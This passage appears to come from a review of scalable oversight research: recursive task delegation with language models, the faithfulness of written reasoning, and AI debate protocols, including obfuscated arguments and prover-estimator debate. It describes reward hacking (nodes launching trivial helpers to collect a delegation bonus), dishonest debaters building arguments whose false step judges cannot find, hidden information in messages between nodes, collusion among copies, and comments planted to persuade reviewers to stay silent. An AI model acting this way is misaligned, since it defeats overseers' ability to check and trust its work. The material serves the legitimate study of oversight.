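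They tested faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the model was probably not relying on the reasoning. They also added misleading hints to the prompt, such as examples in which the right answer was always the first option. Answering subquestions in separate contexts made the reasoning much more faithful, but kept only part of the accuracy that step-by-step reasoning adds. Both results make sense because a copy that sees only a small factual subquestion can't skew its reply towards the answer its parent was already likely to give, but also can't use anything helpful in the original question.

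Faithfulness is useful to an overseer because it means the written steps are worth reading. But it doesn't make the answer right or the model honest. A model can faithfully follow its sub-answers to a bad conclusion, as the root did in the photo app review.

### Models that choose their own subquestions

Some recent definitions are almost HCH with a language model in place of the person. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model can pause and write a question. The same model then answers it from a fresh start, perhaps writing further questions in the same way, and the first copy continues with only the answer added to its text. If the calls never finish, the model has no defined output, which is the problem Kennaway raised about Hugh. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) adopts the same scheme and stresses that the working copy has access only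 to its own part of the record. The main difference from HCH is that the nodes are not thoughtful people, so there is no trust to transfer unless someone first shows that the model is trustworthy.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a practical system for texts that are too long for a model to read. Using something very like Ought's pointers, it keeps the text outside the model, in a variable in a Python program, and shows the model only the text's length and a short opening. The model then writes code that searches the text, cuts it up and sends pieces to other models. Nobody tells it how to divide the work. In the main experiments with GPT-5, though, the system resembled a manager with junior assistants more than a tree of copies, because the pieces went to the cheaper GPT-5-mini, which couldn't delegate further in the basic version.

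The table gives GPT-5's scores out of 100 on four kinds of task.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | With code, no helpers | With one level of helpers | With three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and count the entries in a long list | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Find pairs of entries that match a description | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Answer a question from 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
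| Answer a question about a large program | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the documents because the text didn't fit. Nearly all of the improvement there came from letting the model search the text with code, and a standard coding tool that kept the documents in a file did slightly better than any version with helpers. Helpers mattered more when the answer depended on reading almost every line. For counting entries, one level of helpers raised the score from 36 to 56 and cost an average of $0.43 per task, compared with $0.14 for GPT-5 alone.

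Adding levels of helpers did not reliably improve scores. When Zhang and colleagues tested another model, Qwen3-Coder, on questions about programs, its score fell from 66 without helpers to 56 with one level, 54 with two and 44 with three. They attribute the drop to mistakes in the model's code, which did more harm when the helpers also wrote faulty code.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the tests with other models. On shorter lists, Kimi K2 scored 86.6 alone, 60.0 with one level of helpers and 55.0 with two. DeepSeek v3.2 appeared to gain, rising from zero to 42.1 with one level, but it seems to have scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, not because it failed to find them. Each result comes from a single run on 20 questions, so the exact figures deserve little weight. In one failure, DeepSeek with two levels of helpers was asked to find "magic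 numbers" in a long text and replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics and had nothing to do with the text. This took over four minutes, whereas DeepSeek alone answered such questions correctly in about four seconds.

These models had little or no training in how to delegate. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained a model specifically for it. The same model works at every node, decides whether to ask for help, and writes the subtasks for its copies. If s is a node's success at its own task, its reward is

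R = s + λ × (average success of its helpers),

where λ sets the size of the bonus for delegating well. In several experiments the model already delegated enough, so they set λ to zero.

The main test was an invented crafting game in which making one item requires other items, which may themselves need crafting. A small model trained on games of medium difficulty completed 73% of the test games alone and 96% with copies of itself. On the hardest games, it completed 20% alone, even though the whole task fit in its context, and 88% with copies. On hard games that it could finish either way, the copies took almost three times as many steps but less than half the time, because many of them worked at once.

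On 50 hard research questions that required web searches, the success rate rose from 24% to 40%. But this time the version with copies was about 18 times slower on questions that both versions answered correctly. Each search depended on what the last one had found, so copies could rarely work at the same time. Harth had argued that good questions often depend on earlier answers. The trained model could partly handle this by asking one question at a time, but it lost the speed that makes a tree attractive.

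Gandhi and colleagues also tried a bonus for the number of helpers that succeeded instead of the proportion. With λ at 0.4, ten trivial successes would add 4 to a node's reward, while solving its own task would add only 1. The model learned to launch many helpers on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success at the real task eventually collapsed. The helpers did what their parents asked, so checking them one by one would have shown mostly competent work and very little sign of trouble. This shows why an overseer has to ask what the subquestions are for, as well as whether the replies are correct. It doesn't show that good nodes form a bad tree, because the faulty reward had also shaped the parents.

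### How much a copy should see

HCH limits what each node knows, and several objections to it were about missing context. *ReCAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a way of dividing tasks without isolating the parts. The model lists subtasks and splits them further when necessary, but does all the work in one shared conversation. After finishing each subtask, it sees the parent task's remaining plan again. The paper compared ReCAP with ReAct, which works through a task in one sequence without dividing it, and with ADaPT, which gives subtasks separate contexts. GPT-4o used each method to prepare dishes in a simulated kitchen.

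| Method | How it handles the task | Success when every action is immediate | Success when some actions take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | One undivided sequence | 38% | 24% |
| ADaPT | Subtasks in separate contexts | 40% | 14% |
| ReCAP | Subtasks in a shared conversation | 70% | 53% |

Separate contexts made almost no difference in the first kitchen and seem to have hurt performance in the second, where a good cook starts one job while waiting for another. ADaPT had no official version for this kitchen, so some of its poor performance may be due to the way Zhang, Chen and colleagues adapted it. Running ReCAP on a set of simpler household tasks cost $118, compared with $38 for ReAct.

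These figures support the engineer's complaint about specialists who know only about lasers. They also point to a difficulty in making one design both capable and trustworthy. Sharing the conversation helped ReCAP, but separating the contexts made the reasoning more faithful in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiment. A shared conversation also exposes every subtask to any misleading text that one of them picks up. The experiments used different tasks and models, so they don't prove that developers must choose between capability and trustworthiness, but the most capable way to divide a task may not be the safest.

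A node also needs to know what its helpers can do. *TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) studied this in AppWorld, a simulated set of nine applications with 457 tools for jobs such as reading messages or buying products. The paper reported a success rate of 69.3% on AppWorld's hardest tasks for its recursive method, using GPT-5.6 Luna. ReAct scored 51.3% with the same model, and a version of ADaPT scored 46.7%. The advertised gain of "up to 40 percentage points" is over a weaker method, which writes a complete plan at the start and scored 29.3%.

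Recursion alone did not raise the score. When Mao and colleagues replaced the organised catalogue of tools with a short list chosen in advance, the method scored 51.3%, the same as ReAct, though it was somewhat more consistent across variants of the same task. The large gain came from the catalogue. An AI agent had sorted the 457 tools into 137 categories before the test, without seeing the tasks. A node could browse this catalogue to find out which operations existed, then divide its task into parts that the tools could carry out. Browsing takes extra model calls, which add time and expense.

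### A million moves in a row

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extreme division of work. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Models that try to write out the whole solution usually fail once there are more than five or six disks.

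Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of gpt-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model. The prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, both of which went into the next prompt. For each move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these tended to come from confused reasoning.

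Suppose an answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance that the right answer wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

If one move in a thousand is wrong and there is no voting, the chance of completing every move correctly is practically zero. Requiring a three-vote lead for each move raises it to about 99.9%. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly. It needed at least three million calls, and one step took 18 rounds of voting.

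This demonstrates impressive reliability, but it is close to the adding machine run by people who don't know what they are adding. Meyerson and colleagues decided in advance what counted as a step and put the strategy in every prompt. A few lines of ordinary code can solve the same puzzle. They say they were testing whether models can carry out a plan, and they leave finding one for later work. They do report promising early results on large multiplications, in which models also voted on how to divide the problem.

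They also argue that tiny subtasks could make AI safer because small models can do most of the work, each call has a narrow job that somebody can audit, and separate copies have less opportunity to collude. These hopes are reasonable, but the experiment tested none of them. If the strategy in the prompt had contained a harmful instruction that looked like part of the puzzle, voting would have made the copies follow it more reliably.

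Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found in *LEAD* that the same approach can fail on a much shorter puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, two groups of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They again supplied the strategy, asked for one move per call and required a lead of three votes. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with n = 11, but in only 16% with n = 12, which takes 168 moves.

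The problem was a few positions on which o4-mini was wrong more than half the time. If the right answer has a 40% chance on each vote, the formula gives it a 23% chance of winning by three votes and a 2% chance of winning by ten. Extra votes therefore make the right answer less likely to win, as in the earlier calculation with shared errors. And because each copy received only the current position, later copies continued from the position a wrong move had produced.

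Pushkin and Abbé got better results by letting the model look eight moves ahead when its first answers disagreed, then taking votes from overlapping predictions. This raised o4-mini's success rate with n = 12 from 16% to 56%. The small amount of extra context let the model detect that an attractive move led to problems later. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models had trouble with largely different positions. This supports the suggestion to use different models at the nodes, though doing so helps only with mistakes the models don't share.

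### Who found the division

Researchers had usually done part of the dividing before the models started. A program cut up the novels, and the prompt included the strategy for the Towers of Hanoi. In the crafting game, the recipes determine which items a player needs next. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that most of their subtasks looked like smaller versions of the original task, whereas many real projects require quite different kinds of work.

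Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by running their system with and without advice on how to divide the problem. They used GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a collection of long problems whose parts depend on each other. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive, choosing its own division | Recursive, with hints about the division |
|---|---|---|---|
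| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| All problems | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did far worse when it had to organise the division itself than when it tried to solve the problem directly. With hints, it did somewhat better than it had alone. Harth would expect this if finding a good division is a large part of the work. The recursive method's results look better in logic and chess, but the model could also write and run programs in those tests, which may account for much of the improvement.

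Models can probably learn some of this skill. In the list-counting task, showing GPT-5 an example of a good division helped even when the example came from an unrelated problem. Gandhi and colleagues' model learned from its rewards when to delegate. After training with a limit of six levels, it built trees up to ten levels deep in the hardest games. The poor results in mathematics may therefore not be permanent, especially since models keep improving. But executing a million steps of a known method is almost no evidence that a system could have found the method itself.

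### Whether the written steps did the work

Wu and colleagues list traceability among the advantages of dividing a task. A person who can read the intermediate steps can find where an answer went wrong. This works only if the steps she reads produced the answer.

Messages between nodes are sometimes good evidence of how a system reached its answer. In the Towers of Hanoi run, the only information a copy had about earlier moves was the current position and the last move, so a past mistake could affect it only through that text, and somebody could check each position against the rules. The evidence is weaker when the parent could answer alone. It might ask sensible subquestions, ignore the replies and give the answer it would have given anyway, and the record would look just as orderly. A researcher could detect this with the method Radhakrishnan and colleagues used, altering a reply to see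 whether the final answer changes. The main results for the newer recursive systems are success rates, which don't show whether the answers depended on the sub-answers.

What a model writes inside a node is harder to interpret. With ReCAP, the model normally writes down its thoughts along with its plan. On a cheeseburger recipe, it succeeded 80% of the time with these thoughts and 60% when it produced only plans and actions, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues regard the two rates as comparable. If they are right, the model did much of the necessary thinking without writing it down. A long written record can also look thorough without adding anything. Wang describes DeepSeek spending over 12 minutes on a question about how often a label appeared in a list, producing numbered steps and checking answers it had already found.

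Training could also change what the messages mean. Gandhi and colleagues let helpers return any kind of data to their parents and rewarded nodes for success. This reward does not require the messages to be understandable to a person. Nothing indicates that their model's replies contained hidden information, but the thumbnail in the photo app shows how ordinary-looking data could carry more information than its label suggests.

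The amount of reading is also a problem. If an overseer spent ten seconds on each of the three million answers in the Towers of Hanoi run, she would need more than four years of full-time work. She could instead write a program to check the moves, because the rules of the puzzle are exact. No such program exists for advice about an economic policy. She would have to read samples or ask other models to read for her, and then she would again have to decide whether to trust those models.

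### Comparing the tree with one of its nodes

Bad behaviour by a large group of agents would not by itself be evidence against HCH. Suppose a developer wanted a thousand copies of a model to work separately, but the copies found a way to exchange messages and hundreds of them joined in something harmful. That would fit Wentworth's worry about what spreads through a large group. But if nobody had checked how the copies behaved alone, we couldn't learn from this whether trustworthy parts can form an untrustworthy whole, because some or all of the copies might have misbehaved on their own.

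To find that out, a researcher would have to measure the trustworthiness of a tree and a single copy in the same experiment. She could first count how often a model that reviews software conceals a security flaw when it works alone. Then she could give the same programs to trees of 10, 100 and 1,000 copies and count again. She would have to record ordinary mistakes separately, since a tree might be better at finding flaws and still conceal more of those it finds.

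The success rates reported so far can't replace this measurement, because two trees could have the same score on an ordinary test and differ greatly in safety. Suppose a model acts badly on one task in a thousand, independently each time. A tree of 100 copies then has about a 9.5% chance of containing at least one bad reply. If the other copies catch nearly all bad replies, the tree could be safer than the single model, but if one bad reply is enough to corrupt the final answer, the tree would fail this way about 95 times as often as the single model.

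Voting handles random lapses well, so the researcher should also include harder cases. Some programs should have comments that try to persuade the reviewer to stay silent, written so that the same argument reaches many copies. Others should have flaws that arise between functions, like the one in the photo app. Detecting rare failures would take a great many trials. Even 3,000 reviews without a single concealed flaw would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one in a thousand.

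## Whether anyone can find the false step in a very large argument

Debate works only if someone can find the flaw in a false argument. When Alice miscounted the primes up to 16, Bob could count each half of the range himself and challenge a half she had got wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report that people debating harder questions were often sure their opponent's argument contained a mistake but didn't know which step was wrong.

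### Debates about icebergs and trains

*Writeup* describes experiments by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, who wanted a way for a judge to get correct answers from experts in a subject she doesn't know. In the later experiments, people argued for different answers to physics questions, for example about icebergs, a train on a circular track or a ball on a string. The judges had to pass a short test of attention and critical reasoning. They also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate questions would be too hard for them to answer alone.

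The organisers found remedies for several dishonest tactics. Some debaters avoided giving precise answers, so the organisers made each side state a list of claims and continued the debate on one of them. Others used ambiguous words and decided later what they had meant. The remedy was to cross-examine a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the statement. Since people can't be copied, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point could answer instead. A debater could also make true claims that were misleading together, as in the photo app review, so the new rules let the opponent challenge the step from the claims to the conclusion.

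Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, a debater could build a long argument for a wrong answer to any of their physics questions, and it would look like an honest one. They published a few of these arguments as trees, in which each claim rests on the claims below it. At the early branches it is unclear which half contains the mistake, and there seems to be no easy way to find it without reading every node.

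The honest arguments were also long. The researchers drew parts of two of them as trees for comparison, and each part alone had more than 20 nodes. At the bottom of these trees, the two sides disagreed at most about whether a claim was nearly certain or 96% likely. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. They hadn't systematically shown the bad arguments to other experts, so we don't know how often an expert new to the argument would have found the flaw.

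### One false step in a hundred

Someone making an obfuscated argument doesn't need to know where it fails either. She starts with the answer she has to defend and picks a related claim that is probably true if her answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The claim has to be substantial enough to support her answer even if it is false. She argues that the claim is true and that it implies her answer, then defends both points in the same way. After many repetitions, she is either defending something true or has a large stock of false claims to build on.

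Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic. Suppose that F is false and that A has a 50% chance of being true. The debater asserts A and A → F ("if A, then F"). Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it is A → F, and otherwise it is A. She then supports each assertion with two more, using new claims B and C that also each have a 50% chance of being true.

| What she asserts | What it helps to support | When it is false |
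|---|---|---|
| B → A | A | A is false and B is true |
| (B → A) → A | A | A is false and B is false |
| C → (A → F) | A → F | A is true and C is true |
| (C → (A → F)) → (A → F) | A → F | A is true and C is false |

Each of the four assertions has a 25% chance of being the false one. After seven rounds of splitting, there are 128 assertions and still exactly one is false, and she knows no more than her opponent about which one it is.

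If an argument has 100 steps and one is false, a judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. To have a 95% chance, she would have to check 95 different steps. If she can't fully verify any step but gives each an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. She will also give 37% to a sound argument whose steps look the same to her. For both arguments, one debater says the steps can be trusted, and the other replies that there must be a mistake somewhere but can't say where.

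Even when the honest debater can't find the false step, the judge sometimes has other clues. A quick test shows that RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long, has factors, but nobody has publicly found them. A dishonest debater can claim that it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but she would have to factor the number to be sure which. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater can explain that factoring is much harder than checking the proof behind the test, so if nobody finds a mistake in the proof, that is some evidence that the proof is correct. A physicist, however, might have only a feeling, from solving many similar problems, that her opponent's approach will get messy, and she may be right but unable to justify it to the judge.

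Obfuscation also weakens the result that debate can reach every problem in PSPACE, because the proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano think the judge can trust only conclusions in a smaller class called MA. Roughly, these are conclusions with a written proof that a judge can check quickly using random choices. They consider this a serious restriction, because an expert is often justified in being 90% sure of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

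### The same problem in amplification

In amplification, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is splitting a question into subquestions, some of which the model can't answer. Suppose the person at the root wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime. If it isn't, it must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the numbers up to the square root into 100 ranges and asks a copy of the model about each one. The model can't factor the number, so it gives the most likely answer for each range, which is "no factor here". That answer is right for 99 of the ranges, because RSA-2048 is a product of two primes and only the smaller one lies in these ranges, but the one wrong answer leads her to conclude that RSA-2048 is prime.

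If she had asked the model directly, it might have run the quick test and given her the correct answer. Because she divided the question instead, distillation would train the next model to give the worse answer. Voting doesn't help, because the copies all make the same reasonable guess. A careful person who knows about the test would not divide this question into ranges, but with a question about physics or economics she may not realise that her subquestions are harder than the original.

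In the comments under their report, the researchers explained that nobody can always tell a tree like this from a good one without unpacking the whole tree. They promised a longer account, which a later reader couldn't find. Christiano wrote in 2023 that there was little sign yet that obfuscation was a practical problem for modestly superhuman systems, but he saw it as a big part of the obstacle to scaling debate or amplification indefinitely.

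### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid obfuscation in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* by making Alice write out her complete argument. They describe the task as a set of instructions with T steps, some of which call for a human judgement. The simplest version of their protocol that can handle any such task works as follows:

1. Alice carries out all the instructions and records the result of every step.
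2. Bob reads the record and names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

The debaters have to predict what a person would say wherever the instructions call for a judgement, while the judge asks a real person. An honest debater needs to do only about T log T work, and can win even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. In the 100-step example, Bob checks all 100 steps and finds the false one. He can do this because every step must be one a person could judge, given enough time. A physicist's hunch doesn't qualify until somebody expands it into such steps, and for some hunches the expansion may be too long to write.

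Real people disagree, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study because of its methods and estimates that 75% of raters would agree it has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%.

Bob may let small errors in such estimates pass, and over a long argument they could add up to a wrong conclusion. The protocol therefore needs a stability condition. Write M for the instructions, x for the question, and O and O′ for two sources of human judgement that may answer the same query z with different probabilities. The instructions are *K-Lipschitz* if, for every alternative O′,

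|P[M says yes to x, using O] − P[M says yes to x, using O′]| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any z).

So if the probability of each judgement changes by at most δ, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than Kδ. Suppose a final "yes" requires all 100 judgements to be favourable, and each is certain to be. Lowering each probability by one percentage point reduces the chance of a final "yes" from 100% to 37%, so K must be more than 63.

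The number of human judgements grows with K², so the protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of T. The number can be large even when K is a small constant. In the published protocol, the judge takes 192d² log 100 samples of the disputed step, where d is 150K. With natural logarithms, that is about 20 million samples when K is 1, though constants in proofs of this kind are often far bigger than a practical version would need.

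### Betting on where the mistake is

The original debate was appealing because the debaters only had to examine one branch of the argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to keep that advantage without requiring Bob to find the mistake. Alice, the *prover*, divides the claim into parts, and Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely the parts are to be true.

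1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice divides the claim into q subclaims. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. Alice bets that Bob's earlier probability for the whole claim was too high or too low. A random draw from his new probabilities settles the bet.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process on it. At the bottom, a person judges the claim and settles the last bet.

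If Bob's probability was p, each bet pays Alice

(size of the bet) × (outcome − p)

when she says p is too low, and the negative of that when she says it is too high. The outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. Whatever Alice wins, Bob loses.

Suppose Alice offers the argument with 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob is sure that exactly one step is false and gives each step a 1% chance of being that one. Each step then has a 99% chance of being true, but the chance that they are all true is zero. This matches his opening view that the conclusion is false, so Alice can't profit from an inconsistency. If she picks a step and bets that 99% is too low, she wins 0.01 units 99 times in 100 and loses 0.99 units once, for an average of zero. She could do better only if she knew more than Bob about where the mistake was.

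But Bob can treat a sound argument the same way. Alice knows that all 100 steps are true, but Bob gives the conclusion a probability of 0% and each step 99%, and at the bottom she can only show that he was wrong by one percentage point. To reward honesty, the protocol makes the bets larger in later rounds. With one level of division and bets that grow by a factor of 100, Bob saves 0.0001 units by denying the conclusion at the start but loses 0.01 at the bottom, so he would have done better to tell the truth. The bets have to grow faster when a conclusion is more sensitive to small errors in its parts, so the theorem needs a measure of that sensitivity.

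### What the theorem assumes

Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims, and let M_D be the rule that combines them. A division is *ρ-stable* if

P[M_D(z′) ≠ M_D(z)] ≤ ρε

whenever z′ is a set of answers in which each one has at most a probability ε of being wrong. This has to hold for every pattern of errors, including the most damaging one.

For example, suppose that 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and somebody then discovers flaws that reverse ten of those 40 results. The studies are now split 30 to 30, so there is no longer a majority. If the flaws are equally likely to affect any ten of the 40, each of those results has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is certain to change. So ρ is 4, and it would still be 4 with 600 studies in the same proportions. If a conclusion needs all of its q parts to be true, ρ is q.

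The theorem makes other assumptions as well. In the table, A is Alice's strategy and x is the original question.

| Assumption | In symbols | A question that may violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is yes or no, a proof of it exists that someone could check with enough human judgements | L ∈ NTIME^O(T) ∩ coNTIME^O(T) | Whether a policy will still look wise in 50 years |
| Alice can answer every subclaim in her division | A(x, yᵢ) = zᵢ for every subclaim yᵢ, with probability at least 1 − γ over the questions | A diagnosis that a doctor recognises but can't break into findings she is sure of |
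| Small errors in the parts have a limited effect on the whole | ρ-stability, with probability at least 1 − γ | Whether a long mathematical proof is correct |
| Human judgement is right at the bottom | O defines the correct answer | Whether a persuasive message is honest |

If the assumptions hold and the argument has d levels of division, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. This holds for all but a fraction 2γ of questions. For any strategy that Alice might use, there is also a Bob who can keep her average payoff to at most

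P[Alice's answer is right] / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

Bob can make η as small as he likes by working harder. Once η is small enough, Alice loses by giving wrong answers. The limit on her payoff holds whether or not her divisions are stable. If she can find only unstable divisions, the protocol rejects her sound arguments along with the unsound ones, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as erring on the side of safety.

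The requirements grow quickly, though. With ρ at 4 and five levels of division, the honest payoff is only one part in 4,096, and Bob's errors must be smaller than that. The bound on his effort also contains a factor of 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of parts into which Alice divides a claim. This factor is about 4,000 for four parts and about a billion for ten, so Alice would have to divide the 60 studies into small groups over several rounds. If every step of an argument must hold, the protocol saves no work. An argument with two subclaims in each of seven rounds has 128 steps, and it takes on the order of 128 debates to get a useful training signal.

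The photo app review is an example of an unstable argument. Suppose 300 functions could each hide the user's contacts in a thumbnail. The claim that no thumbnail contains them depends on all 300 functions, so ρ is 300. If the app blurs every thumbnail enough to destroy data hidden this way, the contacts can leak only if the blur also fails, and ρ falls to 1. A developer can therefore sometimes make a claim stable by changing the product. This isn't possible in mathematics, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, and use probabilities only for the rest.

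The theorem proves that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training will find him. The proof builds Bob with a procedure that nobody can run, because it needs the correct answers at every step. The proof also fixes Alice's strategy before Bob chooses his. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend imitating this order by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The guarantee concerns average payoffs, so the judge may still pick the wrong side in a particular debate.

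An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability by how likely each subclaim is given the others, whereas the corrected version, dated July 2026, uses each subclaim's overall probability. Three researchers who joined as authors found the error and repaired the proof. Barnes and Christiano had doubted that a judge could recognise a bad argument by its appearance, partly because mathematicians have sometimes believed a faulty proof for years.

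### Checking without a second debater

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether developers can count on two equally capable models, at least one with a reason to be truthful. They study methods that use a single untrusted model, the prover, and a much weaker checker. An earlier proof shows that no such method can work for every task that relies on human judgements. If the result depends on every judgement being correct, the checker has to look at all of them.

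One of their solutions is to require the task to be *robust*, so that the result stays the same if a small share of the judgements are wrong. Suppose the result holds when up to 5% of the judgements are wrong. If more than 5% are wrong, 59 random checks will find at least one error about 95% of the time. The prover has to commit to its answers in advance, using a kind of checksum, so that it can't change them to suit the checks.

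Chen and colleagues suggest that organisers could make many tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but not against a prover who chooses which judgements to falsify. In an argument with 100 essential steps, the prover can reverse the result by changing one judgement in 100. If 11 people judge each step, the prover has to change six judgements out of 1,100, which is an even smaller share. The argument's conclusion must therefore hold even without any one of its steps.

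*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers a person deciding whether to accept a language model's claim. She may ask anything, but only certain checks count as evidence. For each check, the designer of the task must supply a limit on how often a false claim could pass, whatever the model says. She accepts the claim once it passes enough checks, and rejects it if it fails one or she runs out of rounds.

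If one of a conference schedule's 20 requirements conflicts with the records, checking one requirement at random will miss the conflict 95% of the time. Other tasks have much better checks, such as a random test of whether two tables of numbers were multiplied correctly, which misses a mistake at most half the time. The table shows how many passes the person needs to limit her chance of accepting a false claim to 5%, assuming she makes no mistakes that let one through. The last column assumes that, for a true claim, the model answers adequately and she checks correctly in 99% of rounds.

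| Chance that a false claim passes one check | Passes needed | Chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 95% |
| 80% | 14 | 87% |
| 95% | 59 | 55% |
| 99% | 299 | 5% |

The last row matches the argument with one false step in 100. Random checks are useless there, since she could read the whole argument in a third of the time. She should also check all 20 of the schedule's requirements instead of sampling them. The method is more useful when one small check has a good chance of exposing an error anywhere in the claim.

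Zhang and colleagues prove that their limit on false acceptance holds even if the model adapts to the checker's questions and the rounds aren't independent. They also allow for a checker who makes mistakes, gets tired and spreads her effort over several checks. In one example, five small checks of a matrix product meet both their error targets, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort doesn't. But they assumed rather than measured how demanding each task would be.

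They tried the idea on two sets of difficult exam questions, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, with a second language model in place of the person. The answers that the second model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others. In two further tests, the first model had to defend a wrong answer, and the second rejected most of these defences. No people took part, and most exam questions don't come with a proven limit on how often a false answer can pass. The simulations are therefore evidence about how well models question each other, but they don't test the theorem's assumptions about people.

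### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, used one to work out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) starts with a claim about the safety of an AI system and supports it with subclaims. If the subclaims don't logically imply the claim, a "side-claim" has to explain why they are enough. The case should also address *defeaters*, reasons the argument might fail.

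The root in the photo app review needed a side-claim of this kind, and writing one might have exposed her mistake. However, a safety case can itself be a long argument in which one false step is hard to find. According to the sketch, its own argument "is not strong with current techniques", and developers need much better techniques before they can rely on it.

Irving helped write both the sketch and the paper on prover-estimator debate. The paper notes that people may make systematic errors when they judge claims, that debaters may hide information in the subclaims they choose, and that the full case has many more gaps. A developer would also need evidence that training had brought both debaters close to their best play, and that the model would remain honest in use, since the theorems don't cover a model that behaves differently after training.

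*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the more general criticism that safety cases for AI alignment mostly justify a system after its developers have built it. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use the safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. In the photo app example, a team that considers stability early can add the blur, but if it writes its argument only at the end, the argument depends on 300 claims all being true.

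### How to tell whether an argument is stable

These protocols remove only part of the need to trust HCH. Prover-estimator debate removes the need for an opponent who can find every flaw. But in both versions of debate, the theorems define the right answer as the one people would reach by checking a complete argument step by step. This is very close to assuming that a large tree of people gives the right answer. Barnes and Christiano roughly equate the existence of such arguments with the factored cognition hypothesis. If people share a blind spot about the steps, a stable argument can still lead them to the wrong conclusion.

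A researcher can at least try to measure stability. She could take arguments for conclusions she knows are right, change some of the sub-answers, and see how often the conclusion changes. Changing sub-answers at random would make the arguments look more stable than they are. In the drug example, if each of the 60 studies independently has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, on average about 35 will still favour the drug, so the conclusion usually stays the same. Under the most damaging pattern of errors, each of the 40 favourable studies still has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is reversed every time. She would therefore need to search for damaging patterns, perhaps by training a model to find them. The arguments should come from a trained prover, because the theorem requires stability for the divisions that Alice would use.

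If Alice's average payoff is close to an honest prover's, she is probably giving correct answers, provided that Bob is playing well. A weak Bob would let her profit from lies. To test for this, the researcher can stop training Alice, continue training Bob against her, and see whether her payoff falls. The researcher can also tell Alice to defend wrong answers to questions that the judge can't solve, using the longest and most confusing arguments she can construct. If Alice earns as much from these as from honest arguments, and training Bob further doesn't change that, obfuscation still works against these debaters.
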